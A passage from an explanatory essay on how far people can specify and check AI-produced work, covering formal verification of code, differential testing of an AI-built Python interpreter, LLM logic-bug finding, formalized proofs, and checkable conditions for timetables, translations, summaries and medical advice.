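| The zlib compression code in Linux | Agreement with the zlib standard | RFC 1950, a published document |
| A new interpreter for part of Python | Agreement with a formal description of how Python behaves | CPython |

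The last two come much closer to full functional specifications, and in both cases people had settled the intended behaviour long before the AI system started work. To check the description of Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases.

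Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about verification but points out that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The table contains at least two of those meanings. Someone who heard only that Claude had verified a library might assume that the library's results were right, when the proof showed that certain uses of it couldn't crash.

Detecting wrong results requires other methods. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) looked at logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how a program should work and rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. It tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. These methods can find bugs without anyone first writing down every rule, but unlike a proof against a full specification, they don't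 show that no bugs are left.

### Which other kinds of output can people specify?

Mathematics is the clearest case beyond code. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. That one sentence specifies what a proof must establish, although Andrew Wiles's proof took 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that experts needed months to verify the proof by hand, and that mathematicians have since worked for years on putting it into a form computers can check. Once a computer has checked a proof, readers need only confirm that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should, though the example with 3ˣ = 5 shows that this still takes care.

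Other outputs allow some exact conditions but leave a lot to judgement.

| Output | A condition people can state exactly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A staff timetable | Every shift has enough people, and nobody works two at once | Whether the staff find it fair |
| A translation | Every number in the original also appears in the translation | Whether the meaning is right |
| A summary of a report | It has fewer than 300 words, and its quotations appear in the report | Whether it leaves out the main point |
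| Advice about a medicine | The dose is within the approved range | Whether the medicine suits this patient |

The timetable is closest to code. A manager can add conditions, such as a limit on how many weekends each person works, until they cover most of what matters. The conditions for the other three are more like presence and range checks, so a summary could meet both of its conditions and still mislead readers.

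However, the reasons differ from those in the contract studies. Sando's developers could have written stronger clauses for their search engine's indexing component, and better tools or training might have helped them. But nobody knows how to write a formula for "includes the main point", so an AI system can't draft one for a person to approve. It could suggest more things to check, such as whether the summary mentions each of the report's recommendations. Somebody would still have to read the report to judge whether those recommendations were the main point.
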